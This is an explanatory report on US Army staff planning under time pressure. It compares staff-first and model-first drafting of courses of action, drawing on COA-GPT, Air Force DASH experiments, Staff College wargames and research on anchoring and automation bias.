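# Drafting a military plan before consulting a language model when planning time is short

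## What does a planning staff do, and how much time does it get?

A military staff is the group of officers and senior enlisted soldiers who help a commander understand a situation, decide what to do and turn the decision into orders that other units can carry out. In the US Army, every battalion, brigade, division and corps has one. Before a staff can write an order, it needs a course of action (COA), which is one broad way to accomplish the mission, set out as a sketch and a short written statement. Staffs have always worked these out themselves, but a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write text on request, can now supply one in seconds or minutes.

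In staff-first drafting, planners write their own course of action before anyone on the team sees a language model's proposal. In model-first drafting, they start with the model's proposal, then check and edit it. Staff-first drafting takes time that a hurried staff may not have, while model-first drafting risks anchoring, in which an early proposal influences later judgement more than its merit warrants. Comparing the two requires some knowledge of how a staff uses its time.

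### The staff and its commander

The U.S. Army numbers its staff sections. Its 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations* lists personnel as section 1, intelligence as 2, operations as 3, logistics as 4 and signal as 6, and those numbers still hold. Section 5 was then civil-military operations and is now the plans section of a division. A "G" before the number marks a division or corps and an "S" marks a brigade or battalion, so the S-2 is a brigade's or battalion's intelligence officer. A chief of staff, or an executive officer in smaller units, runs the staff and draws up the planning timetable.

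The planning team for a mission usually includes someone from each "warfighting function", the Army's name for the broad kinds of work in a fight: intelligence, movement and manoeuvre, fires (artillery and other long-range weapons), sustainment, protection, and command and control. The commander gives the team guidance, chooses among its proposals and is responsible for the result.

*Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a Center for Army Lessons Learned handbook for junior leaders, says that the commander also analyses the mission while the staff is analysing it, and so has a frame of reference for judging the staff's work quickly. Army practice therefore already has commanders form a judgement separately from the staff work they review, at least during mission analysis.

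### The seven steps

A U.S. Army headquarters with a staff plans using the military decision-making process, or MDMP. Headquarters that command more than one service use a comparable seven-step method, the joint planning process. This description of MDMP follows the Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a working manual for staff officers.

| Step | What comes out of it | Does it need a finished COA? |
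|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | Planning timetable, the commander's first guidance, first warning order | No |
| 2. Mission analysis | Picture of enemy and terrain, list of tasks, assumptions, mission statement, commander's intent and planning guidance, second warning order | No |
| 3. COA development | One or more COAs, each with a sketch and a statement | No, this step makes it |
| 4. COA analysis | A war game of each COA and a matrix that lines up the units' actions in time | Yes |
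| 5. COA comparison | The COAs weighed against common criteria | Yes, normally two or more |
| 6. COA approval | The commander's choice | Yes |
| 7. Orders production, dissemination and transition | The operation order | Yes, the approved one |

Mission analysis takes in the most material. Staff officers read the higher headquarters' order for the tasks it states (specified tasks) and those it doesn't state but that are necessary (implied tasks), then identify the essential ones that must appear in the unit's own mission statement. The intelligence section, with help from the rest of the staff, works out how enemy, terrain, weather and civilians will affect the operation. Each section continually works out what the facts mean for the plan. In one worked example from the U.S. Army guide, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel on hand, enough to manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The staff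 should therefore ask for 400,000 more and draw a line on the map beyond which the brigade will not advance if the fuel fails to arrive. The Army also warns planners at this stage against assumptions that rest on bias, preconception or wishful thinking, a warning that concerns human planners and predates language models.

Staffs may go back to an earlier step when they learn something new, but the dependency in the table's last column is still firm. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, an Army paper on how divisions plan in large-scale combat operations, Major John Harrell (2026) reports that divisions often try to fit COA development and COA analysis into a single meeting. He says this does not work, because the war game needs the product of COA development. A delay in finishing a COA therefore delays the war game, the commander's choice and the order, unless the staff makes up the time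 elsewhere.

### What a course of action contains

Unlike an order, a COA leaves out most of the detail that units need, although the U.S. Army expects that subordinate units could fight from a COA in the worst case.

Planners build the plan in layers, starting with a sketch of the boundaries and objectives that higher headquarters has set. They add the terrain that matters and the enemy's expected plan, showing enemy units two levels below their own (a brigade staff shows companies). Next they add their own forces as they currently stand and compare the two sides' strength. Then they generate options, starting with the decisive operation, which directly accomplishes the mission, and the shaping operations, which create the conditions for it. If a brigade has to take a river crossing, the decisive operation might be one battalion's assault on the bridge, and a shaping operation might be another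 battalion's attack to pin down the enemy reserve.

Next the planners allot forces to each action, starting with the decisive one. They can check their work against the Army's minimum planning ratios, rules of thumb that call for three attackers to one defender in a deliberate attack and allow one defender to three attackers in a deliberate defence. They then add intelligence, fires, protection and supply, mark the points where the commander will probably have to make a decision, and assign a headquarters to control each group of units. Finally, they tidy the sketch, write the statement and end the step by briefing the commander.

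A COA has to pass five tests before it goes forward:

- Feasible: the unit can do it with the time, space and resources it has.
- Acceptable: the likely gain justifies the cost and the risk.
- Suitable: it accomplishes the mission and stays within the commander's intent and guidance.
- Distinguishable: it differs in substance from the other COAs on the table.
- Complete: it covers the whole mission, including how the shaping and sustaining efforts lead to success in the decisive one.

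All of these except the fourth apply to a single COA. The fourth compares COAs, so a staff with only one cannot apply it. This matters when planning time is short, because one of the first things a hurried commander will do is cut the number of COAs.

To produce several COAs, the staff can split into teams that each write one. This is faster, but the teams vary in expertise and do not know what the others are doing. The whole staff can instead work on each COA in turn, which keeps the experts involved throughout but takes much longer.

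### The eight-hour clock

Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, the Army's basic rule for dividing time, a headquarters uses no more than a third of the time between receiving a mission and executing it. It leaves the rest to its subordinate units, which have to make their own plans, rehearse, move and load. The headquarters' share starts when it receives its order and ends when it issues its own.

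Suppose, then, that a staff learns of its mission 24 hours before execution. Staff time is eight hours. The U.S. Army publishes a split for exactly this case, based on 30 per cent for mission analysis, 20 per cent for COA development, 30 per cent for analysis, comparison and approval together, and 20 per cent for the order:

| Work | Time allowed | Finished by (hours after receipt) |
|---|---|---|
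| Mission analysis | 2 h 24 min | 2:24 |
| COA development | 1 h 36 min | 4:00 |
| COA analysis, comparison and approval | 2 h 24 min | 6:24 |
| Orders production | 1 h 36 min | 8:00 |

The published table allots no separate time to receipt of mission, so time for the first guidance and the first warning order has to come from the mission analysis allowance. COA development gets 96 minutes for all the layers described above. If the whole staff works together on each of three COAs, it has 32 minutes per COA. With 72 hours' warning, the same percentages would give COA development 4 hours 48 minutes. With 8 hours' warning, the Army's figure is 30 minutes. The table does not cover operations that must start within six hours.

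Even eight hours is a generous estimate of the staff's working time. One of the Army's techniques is to set aside another 25 per cent for surprises before dividing up the rest, which leaves the staff six of the eight hours and COA development 72 minutes. Another, for staffs without dedicated planners, is to leave three to four hours between steps so that people can attend to the current fight. Three such gaps alone would take more than eight hours.

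If the staff runs an hour over, the subordinate units get 15 hours instead of 16, because the time of execution does not move. If the headquarters is a brigade and each headquarters below it applies the same one-third rule to the time it receives, the battalion staffs lose 20 minutes of planning time, the company commanders lose about 13, and the platoons lose about 27 minutes out of roughly seven hours of preparation. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect in the field. Most of the lost hour comes from people who had no part in the delay, and the largest share comes from the platoons, which will do the fighting.

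A warning order is a short notice that tells subordinate units what is coming before the full order exists, which reduces the planning time they lose while waiting. The first goes out at the end of step 1, with the type of operation, its general location, a first timetable and any movement or reconnaissance to begin at once. The second follows mission analysis, and it serves as the actual order for reconnaissance troops because they set off well before everyone else. These notices let a battalion plan at nearly the same time as its brigade, which the Army calls parallel planning. The U.S. Army prefers an immediate spoken warning order, followed by a written one, to a written one an hour later. Battalions can therefore keep working when the brigade order is late, but they are preparing for a plan they have not seen and may have to redo some of that work.

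The split dates from December 2020, and the Army took its planning chapter from two older publications, one of them a field manual called FM 6-0. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), known as FM 5-0, has since replaced the planning chapters of FM 6-0. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a later handbook, refers readers to the edition of FM 5-0 dated 16 May 2022, while Harrell's references list both that edition and one from November 2024. The 2024 edition is presumably the current one, since it is the newest that an Army writer cites.

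The parts of the method that matter here look stable across the editions. The 1997 manual has the same seven steps, and Harrell still relies on the one-third/two-thirds rule in January 2026. But the Army describes its timelines as generic and expects commanders to adjust them to the mission, so the eight-hour clock is an illustration, and a real staff's timeline may be quite different.

### How a commander may shorten the process

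When there isn't enough time for the full planning process, the Army's first advice is for the commander to work directly with the planners. A commander who does so can choose a COA without waiting for a detailed briefing. Commanders cannot spend all their time this way, but the more time they spend with the planners, the faster the staff can work. Working more closely with the headquarters above and below also saves time, through shared planning sessions, early release of intelligence products, and liaison officers who sit in on the higher headquarters' planning and report back.

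Developing fewer COAs saves the most time. At the extreme, the commander calls for a single COA, with branches (variations prepared in advance), against the enemy's most likely plan. A small group picked by the commander, normally including the intelligence, operations and fires officers, sketches it quickly. The commander war-games it mentally and hands it to the staff to refine. The U.S. Army reserves this technique for severe time shortages, since such a COA is often intuitive and depends on the commander's experience.

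Under a directed COA, most of the staff works out the details of a plan that somebody else has framed, much as it would in model-first drafting. This counts against the view that a staff must always draft for itself. But a commander has read the order, may have walked the ground, and will answer for the outcome, and none of that is true of a language model. The Army's acceptance of directed COAs therefore does not justify model-first drafting without further argument.

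Shortening a step is also different from skipping it. The Center for Army Lessons Learned found that units with little time often skip steps, and reported that most trainers at the Army's Combat Training Centers thought this was the wrong remedy and often harmed the mission. This is the opinion of experienced observers, and the Center's handbook doesn't compare units that skipped steps with units that kept them. It is still direct testimony about staffs, which is scarce on this subject.

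### Division planning in 2026

The best recent description of staffs under time pressure is Harrell's, which draws on what Army observers see in Warfighter Exercises, the large command-post exercises that test division headquarters. In a division at war, one cell controls the current fight while a second (future operations) prepares the next one and a third (plans) works on what comes after that. The plans cell has nine authorised posts and the future operations cell five, in headquarters that sometimes number more than 580 people. None of the nine posts is for protection or command and control, so the plans cell has to borrow those specialists.

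Harrell estimates that a fully staffed plans cell can complete every step of the MDMP in about two days, though it will sometimes have more or less time than that. Completing the entire process every day "is not realistic", he writes, especially with more than one COA. He would prefer that a division instead plan each phase of an operation properly and hold meetings when the fight requires them.

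His observers also saw that in most exercises the divisions skipped COA analysis and went straight from a conceptual plan to publication. Units then fought from planning products with too little detail to coordinate their actions. COA analysis is the step in which a staff tests a COA, whoever wrote it, and producing COAs faster would not by itself restore that step.

Harrell's two days of planning are for a division, while the 24-hour clock fits a brigade or battalion better. If a division's plans cell worked around the clock for two days and the division kept to the one-third rule, the operation would have to be six days away. Under the same rule, a 24-hour clock leaves eight hours for planning, a sixth as much.

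## How long does a language model take to draft a course of action, and how good is the draft?

A language model can write a course of action in seconds, or in under a minute when the problem involves aircraft routes, fuel and timing. In the Air Force's best-known comparison, human teams took about 19 minutes and fewer than half of their plans passed, while 97 per cent of the best software tool's plans did. The problems were much narrower than a brigade attack, and the time excludes the work people did to prepare the data and check the results.

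### From mission text to a plan

The best-documented system is COA-GPT, which the Army Research Laboratory built around a commercial language model. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) published its full instructions in *COA-GPT*, so an outsider can follow each step.

As a first step, before any mission arrives, developers write standing instructions that tell the model to act as a commander's assistant, list the commands it may give to units and set the format of its answer. They also include some doctrine. For COA-GPT, this was a few sentences naming the six forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and frontal attack), the four offensive tasks and the three defensive tasks. The model gets no new training. It works from the text that developers and users supply, a method called in-context learning, so a staff can change the mission or the doctrine by editing that text.

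Next, someone enters the mission. In the laboratory's test, the mission, written as one sentence, was to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective at given map coordinates. A short paragraph gave the names and coordinates of the four bridges, and a structured list gave the type, side and exact position of every unit, including the enemy's. In some runs the model also received a satellite image with the units marked.

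The model then writes one or more courses of action (COAs), each with a name, a short statement of the plan and one command for every friendly unit. The instructions also require it to explain why each COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the Army's five tests. The fifth test is completeness, and a COA counts as complete once every unit has a command, a much less demanding standard than the Army's. The same model writes the explanation, so somebody still has to check the distances, fuel and timings.

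Software turns the plan into arrows on a map. The commander or staff type in corrections, and the model rewrites the plan. Once they approve it, the software runs it repeatedly in a simulator and records the score and losses.

Some systems divide the work among several models, called "agents". An article in Small Wars Journal describes a chain of agents on Vantage, an Army data platform. One agent combines the others' mission analysis into a timeline, a mission statement and criteria for judging courses of action. Another agent turns the results into briefing slides without direct access to the original scenario, so an early mistake can reach the commander's briefing unless a person compares the slides with the order.

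### COA-GPT in a video game and at Fort Irwin

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game that researchers had modified so that its units represented tanks, infantry and aircraft. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river against 17 enemy units. The game's software controlled the enemy, whose ground units took up fixed positions at the crossings and fired at anything in range. A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit destroyed.

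The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023. For each version of the system, the researchers generated five courses of action and simulated each one ten times. Without human help, the text-only version on average beat the earlier AI programs, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn this scenario. The best version, after human feedback, scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did, and the expert lost the fewest.

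The expert never wrote a COA, so this did not compare two planners. The expert played the battle live with a mouse and keyboard and could adjust throughout, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this may explain the extra losses, which seems reasonable. But COA-GPT also had help from the "human feedback", which consisted of the same two scripted instructions every time. The second told the model which unit should take one of the bridges and to send the other ground units in two groups towards the enemy artillery, so much of the improved plan was a person's idea.

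Goecks and Waytowich report that the model generated a course of action in seconds and that producing a final one, including the exchange with the commander, took "just a few minutes". That time doesn't include describing the terrain, and the game supplied the list of units automatically.

The laboratory took a newer version of COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. According to DVIDS, the US military's public news service, leaders at several levels can now draw what they want on a shared map, and researchers can swap components without rebuilding the system. The laboratory wants to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but the DVIDS account gives no scores or measured times and doesn't name the model. The 2024 result is therefore the only published score for COA-GPT, and it came from a model that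 is now almost three years old.

### The Air Force's timed comparisons

The Air Force has published more numbers from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas in which programmers build tools alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. Deb Henley of the 505th Command and Control Wing's public affairs office wrote the official accounts, so they are announcements, not research reports.

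In April 2025, four company teams and one military team built tools to list the ways a force could respond to something it had found, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software produced three times as many valid answers, with errors at about the same level as people's. The unaided run came first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

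DASH 2, in July 2025, was about matching weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people and responded in under ten seconds. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, told Breaking Defense in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. But he said that not all of the software's courses of action would work.

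The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software picked without allowing for cloud. The weapon and target were both real, so a reviewer would have to remember the weather to notice the mistake. The general attributed such errors to the software having been built in two weeks. Henley reports that one change to one tool would have raised that tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

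The tasks in DASH 3, in September 2025, came closest to drafting a course of action. Six company teams and one military team worked with US, Canadian and British operators on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, and the best tool reached 97 per cent.

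The way the test was run explains part of the gap. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of reading, which people tended to forget under pressure. The company with the 97 per cent score had reworked every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could use them.

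Weather, the source of the general's example from DASH 2, was only partly tested. The simulation could not fully represent it, so organisers entered events such as airfield closures by hand.

Breaking Defense attributes the scoring to the Air Force, which also sponsored DASH 3. Neither Breaking Defense nor Henley reports how many plans the percentages are based on, who the judges were, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. There is no published average for the other tools, and 97 per cent is the best of several scores. DASH 3 is good evidence that well-prepared software can beat people on unfamiliar problems under time pressure, but it is little guide to how an experienced brigade staff would compare on the kind of mission it knows.

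In May 2026 the Air Force chained the three functions together in a larger experiment called MASH. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and, a week later, completed five or six in that time with the tool. This is one officer's estimate, and his team had gained a week's practice, but about ten minutes per tasking is probably a better guide than eight seconds to how fast people can work with these tools. Ohlund says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the data analysis is still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no times or scores for the latest DASH.

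| Experiment | Task | People unaided | With software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List possible actions | Not published | Decision time down seven-fold | Errors about level with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 COAs in about 16 min | 10 COAs in about 8 s | Accuracy about level; one tool at 70% |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a COA | About 19 min | Under 1 min | People 48%, best tool 97% |
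| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 1 tasking in 50–60 min | 5 or 6 in the same time | No share published |

### The model as referee at the Staff College

The Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, where mid-career Army officers study staff work, has used models one step later in the process, to war-game courses of action (COAs). *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, in Small Wars Journal, is the participants' account of a game on 12 November 2025. Thirty-two students, in two groups, had spent three days developing COAs for a joint force in the Indo-Pacific. The model then adjudicated, working out what happened when the two sides' actions met.

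In each turn, staff sections entered their units' tasks, purposes and locations in a spreadsheet. The model returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions, fuel and intelligence. The officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to question the result, corrected it if necessary and began the next turn. They completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups using the usual method managed one or two. The Army's official account, published by DVIDS in January 2026, gives an average of about 20 minutes a turn and compares the nine turns with about two in a normal exercise day.

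The participants call this a fivefold gain, but they count nine turns "in total" for both groups. If the groups worked side by side, each completed only four or five, and the gain over a group that managed two by hand is closer to double. Either way, the model's writing can have taken only a small part of a 20-minute turn. The rest went on entering data, reading and discussion. Reading 800 to 1,200 words takes three to five minutes at a normal speed of about 240 words a minute, so the officers cannot have read the whole answer during the huddle.

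In the sixth turn, the model found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the sustainment team had missed. But it underestimated the enemy's missile salvos, so the officers had to raise the enemy's lethality. The participants claim to have identified 40 per cent more risks and branches than the other groups, but they do not explain how they counted, and several of them had built the tool.

In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, another Staff College group reports that the amount of detail in its prompts changed the results. The group first gave the model a detailed prompt that set out every friendly action by warfighting function. The results consistently favoured friendly forces, and people often had to step in. For the next course of action, the group ran two copies of the model, one with the detailed prompt and one with only the main effort and key tasks, and judged the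 second far more realistic. The group concluded that too much detail had constrained the model's reasoning, but a prompt full of friendly actions may also have simply given the model more friendly strengths to count. The evidence comes from one game, and the staff relied on their own sense of what was realistic.

In one turn, the model had three friendly companies fixing more than five enemy companies and keeping 75 per cent of their combat power, while the enemy fell to 40 per cent. The staff thought this too optimistic until the model attributed it to close air support, attack aviation and artillery, which they had assumed would have little effect. When they reran the turn with weaker support, the friendly figure fell to between 55 and 70 per cent. The group took this as proof that the model's logic was sound. The reruns exposed an assumption the staff had not noticed and showed that the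 model's answers moved in a sensible direction, but they can't show that 75 per cent was right.

### Loading, checking and briefing

If the staff used a model only to develop COAs, it could save at most the 96 minutes that the eight-hour schedule allows for that step, even if it wrote perfect COAs instantly. The Air Force's own breakdown suggests an even smaller role for COA generation, which Ohlund counts as one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

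A real staff also has to load the data in a form the software can use, though much of it, such as the terrain, the enemy's likely positions and the friendly units' strength, comes out of mission analysis anyway. The Staff College participants estimated that a new team would need three to five days to set up their game. A unit could do most of this before a mission arrives, since doctrine and equipment data change slowly. It could not prepare the unit list that early, and the second group stressed that staffs must keep this list accurate because combat power calculations depend on it.

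Checking plans is harder to speed up than drafting them. Suppose each plan from a tool has a 70 per cent chance of being valid, the figure for one of the DASH 2 tools, and errors in one plan are independent of errors in the others. Three plans would then all be valid only about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). If each plan had a 97 per cent chance, all three would be valid 91 per cent of the time, which still leaves an invalid plan in roughly one set in eleven. Under the same assumption of independence, the human teams in DASH 3, at 48 per cent, would have produced three valid plans only 11 per cent of the time. Staff work needs checking too, so a fair comparison has to count the checking time for both methods.

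More output takes staff longer to check. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem. Software can rank and filter the solutions, but then the staff depends on the filter. In an Army staff exercise described in Small Wars Journal, intelligence and executive summaries rarely exceeded three pages before the staff used a model. Afterwards they averaged 20 pages. At 500 words a page, that is about 40 minutes of reading instead of six.

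None of these experiments timed the commander's briefing. A model can make the slides quickly, but the commander still has to listen, ask questions and choose, and extra courses of action make the briefing longer.

### Gallitelli's objections

Besides speed, COA-GPT's developers want staffs to be able to develop and analyse COAs at the same time instead of one after the other, and to adapt a plan during the mission. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, said, "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI—we are arming them with it." First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH 3 participant, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point.

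Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, writes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) that a human staff can usually evaluate two or three courses of action, while a system like COA-GPT could offer dozens. He adds that including doctrine in the system's instructions makes quality depend less on who is on shift. This second claim seems too generous to the 2024 version of COA-GPT, whose instructions contained little doctrine.

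He objects mainly to the scoring. COA-GPT's simulator counts points and casualties, which reminds him of the body counts that American commanders used to measure progress in Vietnam. The scoring rules support his objection. A unit that crosses a bridge and is then destroyed earns 10 points and loses 10, the same result as if it had never moved. An even exchange of losses also scores zero. The rules don't count morale, surprise or the effect on civilians. The system also has the exact position of every unit, so plans aren't tested against the false reports and delays that Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, called fog and friction.

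Gallitelli also warns of "tactical overfitting", meaning plans that are perfect for the simulation and fail outside it. Overfitting normally means that a system has learned its training examples too closely, but nobody trained COA-GPT on this scenario. The weakness is in the evidence, because a good score against an enemy that stays in fixed positions is a poor guide to how a plan would do against one that manoeuvres. His remaining worry is that people may trust a fluent answer whose reasoning they cannot inspect, which concerns the staff more than the software.

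His criticism of the scoring applies to one test, and a better simulator could resolve it. The criticism about perfect information is harder to dismiss, because no published account describes a run in which the organisers gave the software false intelligence and measured the effect on the plans.

### Tests of newer models

Public tests of planning have begun to catch up with the models. *WARBENCH* (2026) has language models write courses of action for tactical situations, and another language model grades them against checklists drawn up by three experts in military law. Checklists suit work that has no single right answer, but a lawful plan can still fail for practical reasons, such as running out of fuel. *MA-Bench* (October 2026) is designed to test operational planning itself.

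None of the Army and Air Force accounts from 2026 gives a quality score for a named frontier model. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) attributes the shortage of public evaluations of complete planning systems to security restrictions and commercial secrecy. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 Turbo overall and probably write better plans, but how much better is unknown outside the organisations testing them.

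## What happens when the staff sees the model's plan first?

Officers who read a model's course of action (COA) before working on the problem see an answer before they have formed their own. Psychologists have spent half a century studying how this affects judgement, mostly with numerical estimates. Studies of ideas and plans are newer and smaller, and the best military example is one team in one war game.

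### Anchoring on a number

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They had rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

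The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, but a gap of 55 points between its two numbers produced a gap of 20 points between the estimates. The ratio of the two gaps, 0.36, is called the anchoring index. An index of 0 means that the first number had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the number did. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), anchoring is one of the most robust and widely replicated findings in research on human decisions. The United Nations question is still a reference case, and *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) includes it in a test of whether language models anchor too.

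Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from a number they are shown and stop adjusting too soon. Later researchers proposed that considering a value brings to mind facts that support it. Either could happen with a plan, which gives people much more to start from than a single number.

### Anchoring on a plan

A course of action (COA) is a set of connected decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. Planners allot forces to the decisive operation first, so the choice of decisive operation determines much of the rest of the plan. If a model's COA is an assault on a bridge, the staff can change the artillery timings, swap one battalion for another and add a reserve, but the plan will still be an assault on a bridge. The choice of main effort, the unit with priority for support at a given point in the fight, also limits later decisions. Once the staff has placed engineers and artillery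 to suit one battalion, shifting the main effort to another means redoing that work.

Assumptions are harder to see in a plan the staff didn't write. A COA that puts a brigade across a river by dawn depends on the bridge being able to carry tanks, the enemy reserve staying where it is and the fuel arriving. Planners have to think about at least some of those points when they write the COA themselves, but if they only read it, they have to work backwards from a finished sketch and ask what would have to be true for the plan to work.

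A first COA can also shape the alternatives. The second may turn out to be the same bridge assault with more artillery, which would fail the Army's test that COAs differ in substance. These effects are inferred from how the Army builds a COA, and no one seems to have published measurements of them in a working staff.

Designers have a similar problem called design fixation, a usually unconscious attachment to an existing idea that narrows their search for others. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a team looking for environmentally friendly city transport. Someone suggests electric buses, and the team spends an hour on variations of electric vehicles until an intern who arrived late asks about bicycles.

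In classic experiments published in 1991, Jansson and Smith gave one group a design problem with an example solution and another group the problem alone. Both groups produced about as many designs, but the first group's looked more like the example. Counting the designs would therefore not have revealed the example's influence. A staff that sees the model's plan first can likewise produce three courses of action that all rest on the same idea.

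### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Anchoring can occur with any source, even one that nobody believes, whereas automation bias means favouring a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own sound judgement. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. An officer makes a commission error by keeping the model's route after a scout reports that the bridge is down, and an omission error by never checking the bridge because the model didn't mention it.

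Automation bias and anchoring can produce the same bad plan, but they may need different remedies. Telling the staff that a captain wrote the course of action should weaken automation bias but would do nothing about anchoring.

People are often right to change their minds after seeing advice. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, an operator who always adopted the best tool's plan would have done far better than one who always kept their own.

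Researchers who study advice measure how much weight a person gives it:

weight on advice = (first answer − final answer) ÷ (first answer − advice)

Suppose a logistics officer estimates that an attack will use 300,000 gallons of fuel. The model's figure is 200,000, and the officer settles on 225,000. The officer has moved 75,000 of the 100,000 gallons between the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.75, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

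Whether a weight of 0.75 on the model is too high depends on how accurate the officer and the model usually are. If their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess high or low, the best weight on the model is the square of the officer's typical error divided by the sum of the squares of both typical errors. This weight gives the smallest average squared error. If the officer is typically wrong by 40,000 gallons and the model by 20,000, the best weight is 0.8, so 0.75 is about right. If the model is typically wrong by 80,000 gallons, the best weight is 0.2, so 0.75 is much too high. The best weight on the wheel of fortune was zero, so any movement towards it counts as an error.

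In practice a staff rarely knows the model's typical error, and the errors are unlikely to be independent when the officer and the model work from the same reports. The measure also requires a first answer, so it can't be calculated for a staff that saw the model's COA before forming a view. Plans also can't be placed on a numerical scale the way estimates in gallons can. The nearest equivalent is to list the model's main decisions and count how many appear in the final COA. The staff would have made some of those decisions anyway, for instance if the river has only one bridge, so the count means little without a comparison group that never saw the model's plan.

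In medical studies, people sometimes give advice too much weight and sometimes too little. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their accuracy, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review reports that correct advice raised the probability of a right decision tenfold. That is possible only if they were right at most a tenth of the time without advice, so the figure probably refers to odds.

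*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial that shows the opposite error. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model gained very little of that advantage, either because they discounted its answers or because they asked it poor questions.

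### The Army War College game of 18 July 2025

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war game about US Army Pacific held at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The game was part of a course for staff officers of theatre armies, the Army's headquarters for whole regions of the world. One team, which the organisers called "human-augmented", had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

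The organisers had at first discouraged the team from using the model because of lessons from an earlier experiment. When they allowed it, still early in the game, the team immediately asked the model, Donovan, for solutions. Its plan looked valid but did not account for resource limits. The team worked from the plan and realised it was flawed only about thirty minutes into play. Even then, one player immediately deferred to the model, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the episode delayed needed changes and nearly caused the team to lose the game.

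They present it as evidence of both anchoring and automation bias. The player's remark fits automation bias closely, since the team already had the contrary evidence. The case for anchoring is weaker, since the team may have kept to the plan simply because nobody had yet checked it against the resources. People also miss such problems without a model's prompting, as the sustainment team did with the fuel shortage in the Staff College game. The account of the July game doesn't include results for a team without Donovan on the same problem, so it can't show that the model made the mistake more likely or delayed its discovery.

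Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They do not say what the plan was, how far it exceeded the resources or how long the team took to recover. They also argue against handing staff planning to autonomous AI agents, and the episode supports their argument. But the detail they reported is embarrassing, comes from an exercise at their own college, and is specific enough to be credible.

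The game gives no direct evidence of what effect a staff-first draft would have had. The team had to wait for access to the model, but nothing in the account suggests that the organisers asked the players to write a COA of their own in the meantime, or that the players wrote one. They apparently had no committed plan to compare with Donovan's when it arrived, so the game was an example of model-first drafting that started late.

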